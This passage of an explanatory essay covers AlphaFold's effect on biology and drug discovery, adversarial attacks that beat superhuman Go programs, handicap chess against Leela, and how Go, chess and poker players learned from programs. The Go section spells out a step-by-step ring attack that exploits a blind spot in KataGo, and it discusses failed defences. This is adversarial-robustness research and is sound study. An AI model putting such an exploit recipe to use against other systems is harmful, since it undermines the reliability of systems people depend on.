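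Funding aside, the 45 per cent figure does not show that AlphaFold made anyone more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out other differences between the scientists who adopted AlphaFold and those who did not. They also count any researcher whose papers cite AlphaFold as building on it, which probably overstates how much people use it.

Hill and Stein's figures for the field's total output give another reason for caution. If a quarter of structural biologists had adopted AlphaFold and each had become 45 per cent more productive, total output would have risen by about 11 per cent, but Hill and Stein saw at most a slight rise. They also cite research by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, so some of the difference in output between adopters and their colleagues must predate it.

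The evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study is stronger. Hill and Stein examined about 547,000 well-documented proteins, of which only about 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the rest it was often the first structural information anyone had. After the predictions came out, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on the solved ones. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead of numbers of papers because the solved proteins had already attracted many times more papers. Papers on the unsolved proteins also became much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the idea that it caused the shift.

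AlphaFold helped Andrea Pauli's group discover how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. The group knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of the eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose structure nobody had solved and whose role in reproduction nobody knew. This led the group to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, which they then confirmed with experiments.

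Structural biologists' choice of targets has changed less. If they were leaving the easy proteins to AlphaFold, they would be solving proteins for which it gives low confidence scores, but the average score of the proteins they solve has fallen by only about one point. However, Hill and Stein mention a study by Qian which finds that, within narrow classes of protein, researchers do turn away from those that AlphaFold predicts very well.

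### Designing new proteins

Protein design reverses the prediction problem by starting with a shape or function and looking for a sequence that will produce it. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold 2.

With a structure predictor, protein designers can generate thousands of sequences, predict the shape of each, and send only those that match the intended shape to the laboratory. A match does not guarantee that the protein will do its job, which may also depend on how it moves or how strongly it binds. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (October 2026) announced an open-source model that solves difficult design problems better than its predecessors. Uses for designed proteins include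 vaccines, industrial enzymes and breaking down waste.

### From structures to medicines

When the CASP14 results came out, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, predicted that AlphaFold would change medicine. A structure helps at some points in the development of a drug and hardly at all at others. Hill and Stein divide the process into four stages:

1. Researchers identify a protein that plays a part in a disease, and check that interfering with it would help.
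2. They look for molecules that bind to the protein and then modify the promising ones. A structure is most useful here, because it shows the shape of the pocket that the molecule has to fit.
3. They study how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug and whether it is toxic, mostly in animals.
4. They test whether it is safe and effective in people.

Saquinavir, a drug against HIV, went through all of these. Researchers first showed that the virus needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to reproduce. Structural biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists used it to design molecules that would block the enzyme. American regulators approved saquinavir in 1995. That was exceptionally quick compared with the more usual ten to fifteen years, because the AIDS epidemic had led regulators to speed up their reviews.

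If a drug takes twelve years to develop and finding the protein's structure would have taken one of them, an instant prediction shortens the process by a twelfth at most. The saving could be larger if the structure also helps researchers choose molecules that are less likely to fail later. But AlphaFold doesn't show whether blocking a protein will help a patient, and the weak results on binding strength at CASP16 suggest that choosing molecules remains difficult even when the structure is known.

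Hill and Stein looked for an effect on the second stage by counting published experiments that test whether a molecule binds to a protein. They found no increase up to 2024 in such experiments on proteins whose structure AlphaFold had revealed for the first time. Their estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this research secret, so they may have missed an effect. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021, is trying to discover drugs with the technology.

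The binding experiments also suggest why a sudden supply of structures might make little difference at first. Only about 1 per cent of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample had been tested in any such experiment, while one protein, a target of many antidepressants, had been measured more than 16,000 times. Drug researchers concentrate on proteins whose role in a disease they already understand. Biologists still have to find out what most of the others do, and the growth in basic research since 2021 may be the start of that work.

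There is even less evidence from the clinic. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but they found no such increase for the researchers who used it. By March 2025 they had counted 267 clinical publications with a direct link to AlphaFold 2, including observational studies as well as trials. A clinical paper may mention AlphaFold only in passing, so these figures are weak evidence about whether patients have benefited.

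In April 2026, Hill and Stein thought it was too early to expect drugs developed from AlphaFold's predictions to be on the market, or even in clinical trials. On the usual timetable, a project that began with a structure released in July 2021 would produce an approved drug between 2031 and 2036. Trials will take much of that time, because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

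## Can people still beat superhuman programs?

AlphaFold is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, because it has little to compare them with. Go programs have a similar weakness in positions that rarely come up during self-play, and an opponent can steer a game towards those positions. People can also beat a stronger program by starting with more pieces, though in chess they need a larger head start than players long assumed.

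### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to beat KataGo, which works much like AlphaZero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing that makes one particular opponent blunder and need not work against anyone else.

The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, not copies of itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing at random, so the researchers matched it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions that searched further.

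The first weakness it found was trivial. When KataGo played without search, the adversary could get it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the training. The new adversary found a more serious weakness, which *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack, sets out as a recipe:

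1. Build a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory, with just enough room to survive.
2. Let KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones now form a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside.
4. Fill in the empty points next to the ring. A group in Go stays on the board only while it touches at least one empty point, but KataGo usually plays elsewhere instead of saving its stones.
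5. Capture the whole ring, which normally decides the game.

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until a move or two before it loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any person when it runs 4,096 simulations a move. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When they gave KataGo 10 million simulations a move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 per cent, but the extra search did not solve the problem.

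Amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it scores 97.3 per cent against KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Under the Elo formula, that score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs would have to be rated higher still. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because each player has a single rating for all opponents.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak should win almost no games against such programs.

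People can carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

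### Why the program misjudges a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a likely explanation in the discussion below the blog post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. It could count the empty points around a group by adding those next to each stone to a total passed along from the stone beside it. This works for groups that form a line or a branching shape. In a ring, the total can keep circulating, so the network counts the same empty points repeatedly and the group looks safer than it is.

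Wu supports this with a test. If he edits a position to break the ring but leaves the rest of the fight alone, the misjudgement disappears. He also thinks large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a network that learned only from ordinary self-play would gain little from learning to count them correctly.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 simulations a move. But Wang and colleagues gave the adversary about 50% more training, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

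In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. This program, trained from scratch, reached roughly the level of top professionals.

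| Defended program | Attack | Simulations a move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
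| After nine rounds of training | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves.

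The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, it won almost all its games against the adversaries it had trained on. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 simulations instead of 512. But every defended program lost often to some newly trained attacker that was a poor Go player. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so a current one may be harder to beat.

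The vision transformer's losses are evidence against part of Wu's explanation, because a network that doesn't pass information from neighbour to neighbour still misjudged rings. They don't contradict his point about scarce examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because playing only against an opponent with the same misjudgement does little to correct it.

### Serious gaps or expensive ones?

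Three defences failed in Go, even though it should have been an easy game in which to make a program secure. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and KataGo's average play is far beyond any person's. A human player can explain the ring attack, and how to stop it, to a novice in a few minutes. The failures are good evidence that a high average level of play can hide serious gaps.

The weaknesses were also hard to find. Many people, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited them. Training the ring adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, plus unlimited access to a copy of KataGo that never changed. One commenter on the blog post objected to calling the result a human victory, since an algorithm had found the winning strategy. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with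 computers, and their wins still count.

Pelrine won his games himself, but people may not have found the winning method without a computer's help. For anyone relying on such a program, it matters more that once someone has found a weakness, others can exploit it without repeating the work. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with a method learned from games against KataGo, and he needed no special access to Leela Zero to do it.

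KataGo was also at a disadvantage because its network stayed the same from game to game, whereas a professional who lost a ring this way would watch for the attack in the next game. At poker, Libratus could adapt to some extent, since it repaired parts of its strategy overnight. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program could likewise update itself while attackers are still learning.

### What is a queen worth?

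In chess, giving *odds* means handicapping the stronger player by removing one of their pieces. Ted Sanders, a co-author of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used odds to argue that even superhuman skill can't overcome a large enough disadvantage. He took AlphaZero's rating to be about 3,500 and a pawn to be worth about 200 rating points, an estimate he credits to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. At that rate, removing a knight, conventionally worth three pawns, would lower its rating by 600 points, a rook by 1,000 and a queen by 1,800 or more. Sanders concluded that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush it. Under the Elo formula, the grandmaster's expected score would be 99.7 per cent of the points.

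DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same method, and its developers have put handicapped versions on the chess website Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) uses a much lower exchange rate of roughly 70 rating points per point of material. It values a knight at 3 points, a rook at 4.6 and a queen at 9, so a queen is worth about 630 rating points.

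An ordinary chess program is badly suited to playing a piece down. It evaluates moves as if its opponent will find the best replies, so it rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing a difficult position over a simple one. The first Leela handicap bots used a setting that modeled a weaker opponent. The developers then retrained the network itself on games at knight odds between the existing bot and an engine that imitated strong human players, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*.

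Two matches show how much this helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the earlier bot at knight odds, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. In December the retrained bot played Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven.

The retrained Leela avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated. Kaufman (2025), who helps to run the bots, argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that avoiding equal exchanges is sound strategy against anyone, because it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. He disagrees with some players who attribute Leela's success to tricks that work only on people.

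### The handicap matches

The table gives the time each player had for the whole game, plus any seconds added for each move.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| a knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
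| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| a rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| a queen | players rated over 3,000 at one-minute chess on Lichess | 1 min | 363–83 |

Nakamura's result at knight odds was better than it looks. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that other players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, with no wins.

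Kaufman reported the Caruana, Benjamin and queen-odds results in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Benjamin won the first two of his eight games. The developers then let Leela search 50% more positions, and it did better than Benjamin in the remaining six, though Kaufman accepts that this may be coincidence. He says that in one-minute games at queen odds, even the best players need either another minute or an extra second per move to come out ahead.

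The Jerusalem games are the best evidence about slow chess at rook odds, because the organisers offered prize money and took steps to rule out cheating. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to score evenly against Leela in slow games at rook odds, and about 2,600 at knight odds. In blitz games with three minutes per player, he estimates that scoring evenly at queen odds takes close to the level of an international master, about 2,400.

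These estimates can be compared directly with Sanders's arithmetic. The knight figure for blitz comes from the 4 per cent score, which implies a lead of about 550 points over players rated around 2,700. The slow-chess figure for queen odds is extrapolated by assuming that extra time helps people as much as it does at rook odds, where it is worth 500 to 600 points.

| Leela plays without | Strength by Sanders's arithmetic | Strength in blitz | Strength in slow chess |
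|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | 2,900 | about 3,250 | about 2,600 |
| a rook | 2,500 | about 2,900 | about 2,400 |
| a queen | 1,500 to 1,700 | about 2,400 | perhaps 1,800 to 1,900 |

Sanders's conclusion therefore probably still holds in slow chess, where a grandmaster rated 2,500 would expect about 97 per cent of the points against Leela playing without its queen. In blitz the same grandmaster would expect only about 64 per cent, and in one-minute games would probably lose. Sanders wrongly treated a queen as worth a fixed number of rating points, when its value depends heavily on how long the player with the extra queen has to think.

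The figures are rough. Kaufman has a stake in the project, and many of the blitz games were informal. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games with larger handicaps, argues that the online statistics probably favour Leela, and in one group a single user had played more than a thousand games. On the other hand, Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers and moved at blitz speed even in the slow games, so it might do better with more computing power. Most of the Jerusalem players were also between 12 and 23, and Kaufman suspects that they were stronger than their ratings.

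### What skill can make up for

Skill can make up for a missing piece only if the opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody with an accuracy below 97 per cent beat Leela at rook odds, on a Lichess measure of how closely a player's moves match a strong program's. Some players lost despite scoring above 90 per cent. Their mistakes were rarely obvious, but players of their strength could usually have avoided them with enough time.

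Time matters so much because beating Leela takes many moves. Early in 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize with a score of 20–14. He needed an extra second a move and had a losing record on his first day. Players who beat Leela generally took more than 70 moves, because it steered toward blocked positions in which they could not easily use their extra material.

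Blocked positions can also work against Leela. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, rated only 2082 on Lichess, described a 14-game blitz match at rook odds in the same forum thread as Kaufman's account of Nakamura's matches. Restrepo lost nine games but drew five, as many as Nakamura had drawn. In two of the draws, Restrepo closed the position and moved his king back and forth for dozens of moves while Leela failed to break through. The Jerusalem winners instead simplified into endgames they knew how to win. Both methods limited the effect of Leela's greater skill by leaving it few ways to create problems for its opponent.

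A large head start can't make up for a blind spot either. KataGo had nine extra stones against Pelrine and was by far the better player in ordinary positions, but neither advantage helped it detect that its ring of stones was about to be captured.

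## How did chess, Go and poker players adapt?

Few professionals still try to beat the programs. They play one another under rules that forbid outside help, and between games they use the programs to prepare openings and find their own mistakes. Their tournament moves therefore show what they have learned and can do unaided. The archives of professional Go and chess hold millions of these moves.

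### Did Go players improve?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. The score for a move is

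quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player's move scores 97 if it would win 49 per cent of the time and KataGo's choice would win 52 per cent. To make these comparisons, the researchers generated 10,000 game patterns for each move, 58 billion in all.

The quality of human Go play barely changed for 66 years. It began to rise after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and programs of similar strength followed in 2017.

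The study also measured how early each game departed from every earlier game in the archive. Its *novelty index* is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the sequence new, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. The index should fall over time, because a growing archive contains more sequences. It fell until the strong programs arrived, then rose sharply.

Before then, a novel move was on average about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Familiar moves later improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves about 0.09 points behind. Players had found a way to try new moves with almost no loss in quality. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* made the larger claim that novel moves now contribute more to good decisions than known ones, but these figures show only that novel moves contributed more to the improvement.

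Go players are unlikely to have improved purely by memorising programs' moves. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed these, the rest still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games to the archive, as if people had seen them before 2016. These tests are weaker evidence against partial copying, because a player may have learned a move from a program even if KataGo ranks it second.

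*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. At first, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's top-ranked move. After February 2017, when the first program stronger than any person became publicly available, that loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30 per cent. Players made fewer large errors and chose the program's top-ranked move more often.

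The gains came mostly in the opening. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 points a move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but by 0.05 more over the first 180, which implies a difference of about 0.02 after move 30. Weaker professionals improved somewhat more than the best ones. The bottom fifth reduced their losses by up to 49 per cent and the top tenth by up to 45 per cent, so the programs helped even players who had little left to learn from other people.

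Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty, which is greatest when the board is nearly empty. Repetition probably matters too, because a player who studies an opening will meet it again, while a position from the middle of a game may never recur.

### Watching a program and questioning it

Anyone could study AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but that seems to have helped players very little. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The gap between their moves and a program's barely narrowed after the Lee Sedol match, but it narrowed markedly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out and players could run a strong program themselves.

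South Korea's military service provided a comparison group. Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, during which professional Go players could rarely use the programs and entered at most one tournament a month. After Leela Zero's release, players outside the army improved, while those serving did not. Soldiers practise less than other professionals, but this was equally true before the release, so it does not explain why the groups diverged. However, soldiers play few games, so a modest improvement among them could have gone unnoticed.

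Shin and colleagues conclude in that study that people learned from the program's reasoning and not just its actions. "Reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero displays, which is a list of candidate moves with a win rate and a likely continuation for each. The more useful difference may be that a player could enter her own move and see at once how much it lowered her win rate, which she couldn't learn from a collection of AlphaGo's games.

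Go professionals used to replay a finished game together and argue about where it had gone wrong. In interviews that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said those discussions became "almost meaningless" once a program could show the winning chance after every move. He also used programs to predict his opponents' early moves.

Some of the changes in professional Go did not begin with AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how entangled the fights on a board are. It treats groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network, with stronger links between points that are close together and whose fates change together when a player adds a stone. *Tension* is the network's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many points are linked to one another. For example, two fights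 joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, while three fights all linked to one another at that strength have a tension of 2.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Among amateurs, stronger players produce less tension, so general improvement does not explain the rise. Cerioli and colleagues attribute it to learning from programs, and note that the first good Monte Carlo programs appeared at about the time it began. But those programs played far below professional level, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professional play after the 2015 release of one of them, Crazy Stone. Professionals may have started to choose more complicated positions for reasons unrelated to programs. If so, the strong programs accelerated a change already under way.

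### Scoring players by the programs they copy

All these measures use a program much like the ones that players study. If professionals adopted a fashion from KataGo that was no better than the old one in games between people, their scores would still rise. Game results can't show whether professionals have improved either, because they play each other and so collectively win half their games however well they play.

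KataGo beats professionals so reliably that it is probably right about most of the moves on which it disagrees with them, and the ring positions it misjudges are too rare to affect an average. But the best move for KataGo may be a poor one for a person who will not find the follow-up, and the quality score still gives that person full credit for playing it.

Shin and colleagues' work on novelty does not resolve this objection, because its extra tests concern memorisation. The military comparison strengthens the case that access to programs caused the scores to rise, but it does not show that the players became stronger. Cerioli and colleagues checked their measure against a second program, but that program had also learned by self-play. They also counted captured stones, which requires no program, and found that modern professionals capture more, as the programs do, which is good evidence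 of a change in style.

Choi and colleagues come closest to an independent check, because they also compared win rates, which don't depend on a program's scoring. Players under 27 won 53.1 per cent of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. Their lead grew from about 22 Elo points to about 60. However, the researchers sorted players by their age in February 2017, so the younger group included teenagers who would probably have gained on older players anyway. With adjustments for rank and other differences, the increase falls to 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves account for only about a fifth of that.

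I think Go professionals became stronger, especially in the opening, but by less than the scores suggest. To be more certain, we would need an independent measure, such as their results over many years against one unchanging program at a fixed handicap.

### Two waves of chess engines

Chess players had to adapt earlier. On the Swedish computer rating list, the best publicly available engine was rated 2,712 in 2002 and 2,872 in 2006, roughly the range of the world's leading players, though engine and human ratings are not strictly comparable. Players had to adapt again in the late 2010s, when engines based on neural networks appeared.

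In *Computers and chess masters* (2024), Bilalić, Graf and Vaci looked for both waves in 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. They took each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65, along with their opponents, and compared their moves with those of Stockfish 16. Their main measure, accuracy, accounts for the state of the game, because losing two pawns' worth of advantage hardly matters when a player is winning easily.

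The best chess players improved gradually from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s, when they levelled off. Juniors improved suddenly in about 1999, when home computers were running strong engines and the internet was making game databases easy to reach. Neural-network engines had no visible effect on the top players, whose accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster games and the pandemic's online tournaments may explain the fall.

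Among the top 20, accuracy largely tracked the strength of the best engine, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over several decades will correlate. The juniors' jump is more persuasive because of its timing, but the internet arrived at the same time as the engines, and the study can't separate their effects. Earlier research by Strittmatter and colleagues, which Stafford cites as evidence that engines raised the standard of play, found an acceleration among players born after about 1980. It also found that the share of best moves rose by about 8 percentage points among world champions and their opponents between 1995 and 2010, while Bilalić and colleagues found a rise of about 2 points in the top 20 over the same period.

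The record for youngest chess grandmaster is evidence about juniors that doesn't depend on an engine's scores. Judit Polgár set the record in 1991, at 15 years and 4 months. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months, and it has since fallen only to 12 years and 4 months. That fits a large benefit from the first wave and a small one from the second. The record also depends on how many qualifying tournaments a child can enter, so it supports the finding only loosely.

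Neural programs helped Go players but had no visible benefit for chess players. One reason is that Go players went almost directly from having no useful program to having a superhuman one, whereas top chess players had trained for more than a decade with engines stronger than themselves, and the new engines were only a little better. The study's design may also hide some of the gain, because Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game as well-known theory, and Go players improved most in the opening.

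The chess result also helps test whether the scoring is circular. Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a neural network, so if imitation alone could raise the scores, they should have risen once players began copying neural engines. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said in 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He began to sacrifice pieces for long-term activity, and he went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. But his Stockfish scores were slightly better in 2012 and 2013 than after he changed his style.

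### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players who study with an engine see its moves and evaluations but have to work out the ideas behind them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract those ideas directly. AlphaZero's neural network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched the space of these lists for directions that correspond to concepts, kept the concepts that were both new and teachable, and found positions to illustrate each one.

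Four grandmasters studied the positions. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess blog post about the research, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, Hou is a former women's world champion, and Gukesh won the world title in December 2024. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters learned the concepts. Their result is the most direct evidence that the best players can learn new ideas about chess from a program.

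However, only four grandmasters took part, and learning to find AlphaZero's preferred moves is not the same as winning more games. The circularity is strongest here because AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the standard for judging them. Comparing these grandmasters' later tournament results with those of others who had spent equal time on ordinary positions would show whether the concepts are useful in play.

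### Does a person still add anything to the program?

Kasparov responded to his loss to Deep Blue by proposing that people and machines play on the same side. In León, Spain, in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had the help of a chess program. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. Because the programs caught both players' tactical errors, Kasparov's advantage in calculation mattered much less.

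A person and a program that play together are called a *centaur team*. The best-known evidence for the strength of such teams comes from a 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament, which was open to people, programs and any combination of the two. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used programs. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method for working with programs could beat a strong program alone, or a strong player who used programs badly.

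The amateurs' skill lay in running the programs well, by comparing the programs' recommendations and deciding which positions deserved more time. They can't have won by judging chess positions better than the programs did. Their skill made a real contribution in 2005, but better software could take over that work.

Measuring what a person adds would require matching a centaur team against the same program with the same hardware and opening library, which freestyle tournaments didn't do. At one such event in 2014, centaur teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. These totals are weak evidence that the teams were still better, although writers often quote them as proof. They don't account for how many games each side played, and some teams may simply have had faster computers. A program playing by itself finished first in a similar tournament in 2017, but that result also reflects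 human help, because a person had chosen its hardware and prepared its openings.

Correspondence chess gives people the best opportunity to contribute. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation permits engines. Jon Edwards won its 32nd world championship in 2022. The great majority of games in that final were draws, and careful human direction of the engines may have made the difference in his few wins.

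When most games are drawn, it is hard to detect what a human adds to an engine. If 90 per cent of games are drawn and one player wins all the rest, that player scores 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Human insight could not increase that lead unless fewer games were drawn. The human may have nothing left to add, or the engines may leave so few chances to win that it makes no difference who directs them.

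The evidence doesn't support a single date when centaurs, teams of a person and an engine, stopped being better than engines alone. People clearly helped in 2005, when the best engines were about level with the best players. By the mid-2010s it was hard to show any benefit in games lasting a few hours, though a small one may have survived in correspondence chess into the 2020s. This suggests that people could still improve an engine's play for about a decade after engines overtook them. With a rating gap of several hundred points, a person who overrules the engine will usually be wrong, so a centaur team today would need a good reason each time it did so.

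### Solvers and preparation

Poker players adapted by studying equilibrium play. Since about 2015 they have been able to buy *solvers*, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies on a home computer. The player enters the cards on the table, the hands each side might hold and the permitted bet sizes, and the solver returns how often to bet, call or fold with each hand.

Nobody can memorise all of that, so players look for patterns. In the one-bet game, where the bettor holds either a sure winner or a sure loser, the right frequencies depend on the size of the bet. If the bet is b times the pot, then

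share of bets that are bluffs = b / (1 + 2b)

share of bets that the opponent calls = 1 / (1 + b)

| Size of bet | Bluffs among the bets | Bets called |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% |

A player who learns this table knows that a larger bet should be a bluff more often and that an opponent should call it less often. Real hands are more complicated because most cards are neither certain to win nor certain to lose. Some professionals use something random, such as the second hand of a watch, to mix their actions in the right proportions.

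Even Daniel Negreanu, who was famous for reading people, studied with solvers and coaches for a heads-up match against Doug Polk in 2020 and 2021. He lost about $1.2 million over 25,000 hands with a big blind of $400, or roughly 120 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the results varied as much from hand to hand as Libratus's did, the standard error was about 90 thousandths, so Polk's victory is weaker evidence of superior skill than it might seem from the money.

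It is much harder to tell whether poker players as a whole improved. A chess or Go record shows every decision in full, but a poker player who folds usually keeps her cards hidden, so researchers can't score most folds. A player's results also depend on how fast everyone else has been learning. Solvers did not make exploiting opponents obsolete, because a player who knows the equilibrium frequencies can more easily see when an opponent departs from them.

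Chess engines have turned much of opening preparation into memorization. Players look for moves that the engine rates as only slightly inferior but that an opponent is unlikely to have studied. Such a surprise may work once, but afterwards every rival can check the reply at home. Freestyle chess (unrelated to the freestyle tournaments for centaurs) avoids this problem by starting from one of 960 arrangements of the back-row pieces. Carlsen co-founded a professional tour for it that began in 2025.

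### Cheating and its policing

Players can cheat by using cheap programs that beat the world champion. Chess organisers search players for electronic devices and often delay live broadcasts of the moves to make it harder for accomplices to help. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted cheating after a photograph showed him using a phone in a toilet during a tournament.

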